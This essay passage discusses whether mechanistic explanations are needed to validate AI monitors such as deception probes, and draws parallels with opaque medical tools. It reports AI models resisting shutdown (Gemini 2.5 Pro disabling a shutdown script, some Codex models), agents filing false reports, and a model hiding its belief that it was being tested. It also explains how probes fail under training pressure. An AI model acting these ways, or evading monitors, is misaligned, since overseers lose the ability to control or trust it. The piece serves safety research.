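In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most ambitious argument for explanation. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and at present developers can find them only by trial. Amodei argues that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. That would remove the main weakness of testing on known attacks.

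However, only a nearly complete explanation would give that result. If researchers understand nine of the ten ways to get a model to help with a cyberattack, they can block those nine, but an attacker can still use the tenth. Nanda and colleagues suspect that some legible structure drives most of a network's behavior, but that a long tail of messier rules also matters for performance. They think interpretability has made little progress on those messier rules. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

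There is also a mathematical limit. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* considers explanations that reproduce a model's outputs exactly and that people can check without the model. Such an explanation is in effect a program, because adding a fixed amount of code turns it into a simulator of the behavior. Let L be the length of the explanation, c the length of the added code, and K the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs. The simulator can't be shorter than the shortest program, so

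L + c ≥ K, which means L ≥ K − c

For a list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers with no pattern, K is about 1,000 bits, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the list itself.

This result applies to compact, exact accounts of everything a model might do. It doesn't rule out a useful explanation of a monitor, which can be approximate, can refer to the model, and has to cover only one property. For example, a developer might want to know only whether a deception probe still works when the model is writing code instead of prose. A short account of what the probe detects could answer that even if most of the model remained unexplained.

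### The cost of skipping an explanation

Gerard Boxo argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that a developer who builds a monitor without a mechanistic explanation may still need one to validate it. The developer can fit a probe using only a set of labeled examples, without understanding the model. But showing that the probe detects deception requires other examples that are known to be deceptive, and identifying them may require the understanding that the developer skipped.

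How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. Misuse monitors are the easier case, because a person can read a request for working ransomware and label it without knowing anything about activations. Some requests are hard to label because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A developer can avoid this problem by defining the target by content rather than purpose. If the rule is to flag every request for a working exploit, labelers can apply it by reading the text, though it will inconvenience some honest security researchers. Boxo accepts this and calls probes for jailbreak detection highly reasonable and valuable.

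Text alone is not enough to identify deception, because a model that says something false may be mistaken, playing a role, or repeating a pattern from its training. It deceives only if it internally represents the statement as false and makes it in order to mislead. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, three of the people behind DeepMind's pragmatic post, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector, because they can't confidently label examples as deceptive or honest. The paper considers the proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

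Arithmetic shows how much damage uncertain labels can do. Suppose that a share r of the examples labeled deceptive really are deceptive, and that in the rest the model is only playing a role. If the monitor flags a share t of the real cases and a share f of the role-play, the test will show a detection rate of

r × t + (1 − r) × f

Suppose a test mixes real deception with role-play, and the monitor catches 90 percent of all the examples. If 20 percent of the examples are real, the monitor may catch every real case and 87.5 percent of the role-play, or only half of the real cases and all of the role-play. If 10 percent are real, it may catch no real deception. Collecting more examples in the same way would measure the 90 percent more precisely but wouldn't narrow the possible range for how much real deception the monitor catches. To narrow that range, the developer has to learn which examples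 are real.

Boxo discusses two common ways to produce deceptive examples. One is to instruct a model to deceive, but the probe may then detect traces of the instruction, as Natarajan and colleagues' probes may have done. The other is to build a model organism, a model trained to have a known fault such as hiding its abilities. Researchers must then show that the training produced the intended motive and not just the intended outputs.

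Tests on model organisms need a baseline. If a probe's average score is 3 on the model organism and 1 on the original model, the difference may come from deception or from the extra training. Testing harmless models that went through comparable training would help, but different training methods may shift the scores by different amounts. The models may also write at different lengths or in different styles or languages.

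### Labels from behavior

The best answer to Boxo is that experiments on behavior can often reveal intent. DeepMind's team investigated a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. The model was solving math problems on a computer and knew that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers concluded from its written reasoning that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

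The team thus had good evidence of a benign cause without looking at any activations. But the explanation doesn't hold for every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

A similar experiment could help label deception. Researchers could ask a model the same question with and without a reason to mislead. If it answers correctly without the reason but falsely with it, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The model could still be role-playing, because the added reason may cue it to act out a familiar story. Boxo concedes that extensive behavioral tests may be good enough.

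Another option is to choose a target that can be checked against records. The false reports in AgentDecept contradicted the record of what the model had done, so labelers didn't need to know the model's intentions. A monitor for such reports would also flag honest mistakes, which a developer probably wants to know about. It would miss a model that pursues a hidden aim without telling a checkable lie.

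A reply to Boxo's post argues that developers can use probes to block a model's riskiest actions without first settling whether the probes detect real deception. The reply calls it scary that developers can't check whether the probes will work in deployment, but says using them probably still reduces risk a little.

This is a good argument for adding a probe that takes little compute to existing safeguards, but not for letting it replace any of them. Suppose reviewers read a random 10 percent of sessions and recognize every lie in them, so they catch 10 percent of all lies. They then switch to reading only the sessions a probe flags. If the probe scored 90 percent on role-play but flags only 5 percent of real lies, the reviewers now catch half as many lies as before. Adding the probe to the random sample could only have helped. To justify replacing the sample, the developer needs a bound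 on how many lies the probe misses, which it can't get without reliable labels.

Researchers need labels to find a mechanistic explanation too. In the price task, Huang and colleagues could find where the model stored whether a price was above the lower limit because they could calculate the answer for every question. To find where a model stores an intention to mislead, researchers would need cases where they already know the intention is present.

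An explanation could still make deception easier to label by dividing the task into parts. Researchers can test whether a model represents a statement as false by using statements whose truth they know. They can then test whether a reason to mislead affects the answer by removing the representation of that reason from the activations. Together, these results would be better evidence of deception than a label that records only which instruction the model received, though neither proves it. An explanation may therefore reduce the work of validation, but it can't eliminate it.

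### Accurate but opaque tools in medicine

Doctors have long argued about a similar problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends accurate tools that nobody can explain. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining it. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain.

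A plausible mechanism can mislead doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and certain drugs suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a randomized trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Both parts of the explanation were true, but the conclusion was wrong, and only a trial that measured deaths revealed the error.

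In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma list what could justify trust in an opaque medical tool: checks of the software and its results, tests of whether the results hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They argue that making an algorithm transparent only moves the problem, because people then have to trust whatever makes it transparent. This applies to Anthropic's verbalizer, which is itself a language model. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable result isn't enough by itself for a doctor to decide what to do.

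Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that a less accurate tool that people understand can lead to better results than a more accurate one they don't, because a tool helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output. The same could be true of monitors. A reviewer given only a high score has to search the whole session for the problem, while one who also learns what the monitor responded to can dismiss many false alarms quickly. This advantage depends on the explanation being right. Trials can measure the advantage by comparing reviewers with and without explanations.

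*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known warning about opaque tools. In hospital records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals treated them more intensively. A model that learned this pattern would match the records, but if doctors used it to decide whom to send home, asthma patients could lose the care that had kept them alive. A neural network was the most accurate of the early models built on such data, but the researchers decided against using it on patients.

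The error would have improved the neural network's score on a held-out test drawn from the same records. The researchers found it by reading the rules of a simpler model trained on the same data, not by examining the network's internals. They reasoned that the network had probably learned the same pattern. An understandable model can thus reveal a fault in the data that also affects an opaque one.

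In other respects, AI monitors are harder to validate than medical tools. Researchers can count deaths in a drug trial, and doctors can often check a diagnostic test against a biopsy. Misuse monitors can be roughly checked against careful human labels, but deception monitors have no comparable reference. Monitors also have a shorter record of past use, which Durán and Jongsma rely on as evidence. Aspirin has been the same molecule for a century, so its record could build up in a way that a monitor's can't if the developer may replace the model within months.

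An AI model can also change in response to the monitor that tests it, whereas a tumor doesn't change when a hospital retrains the classifier that looks for it. Developers keep changing the model, sometimes using the monitor's alerts. Activation readouts can fail under deliberate pressure or when developers train a model against them.

Infectious disease is a closer comparison than cancer. In 2006, Ripa and Nilsson described a variant of chlamydia in Sweden that lacked the stretch of DNA that two common tests looked for. Infected people tested negative, went untreated and passed the variant on. Researchers discovered it after an unexpected fall in diagnoses. Knowing which stretch the tests looked for didn't prevent the failure, but it made the cause easy to identify, and the tests could be fixed by looking for a different stretch. If nobody knows what a probe detects, its developer will have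 a harder time working out why it suddenly stopped working and how to fix it. The developer can fit a new probe to fresh labeled examples, but only after noticing the failure.

### How reliable the explanations are

An explanation adds assurance only if it is probably right. In one study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard methods of the time, they found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, describes similar failures in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

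Suppose half of all proposed explanations are right, and a check accepts 90 percent of the right ones. If it also accepts 80 percent of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted explanation is right is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53 percent

The check is barely better than a coin toss. If it accepts only 10 percent of false explanations, the chance that an accepted explanation is correct rises to 90 percent. Developers therefore need to know how often a method accepts false explanations, just as they need to know a monitor's false-positive rate. They can estimate this rate by running the method on a random network or by using it to explain a property that researchers made up.

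A correct label can still omit important information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the name refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John, so someone who relied on it would know something about when the neuron is active but not what it contributes to the answer.

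Shone and Dunlap are nevertheless optimistic about explanations. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, calls the idea a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

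If this holds up, it removes one reason to think mechanistic explanation is hopeless, but it would not yet explain a deception monitor. In a model with a million neurons, 2 to 4 percent is still 20,000 to 40,000 neurons that nobody understands, and a full explanation has to show how neurons work together as well as what each one does. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen by their meaning to detect harmful text, but these neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

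Explanations are more useful when other evidence can confirm them. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers confirmed this with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the correct answer was known. Agents with the verbalizer did better than those without it. This shows that the verbalizer's descriptions can help an investigator find a real problem, but not that any single description is true.

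Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretation could become a richer and more principled way to evaluate models than benchmark scores, but only if people can trust it. To be trusted, an explanation has to make predictions that could fail. For instance, an explanation of a deception monitor should predict one situation where the monitor will miss lies and another where it will keep working, before anyone tests either. A developer who confirms both predictions has a reason to rely on the explanation in similar situations that are hard to test. If the predictions fail, the developer can still use the monitor within the limits that its measured error rates support.
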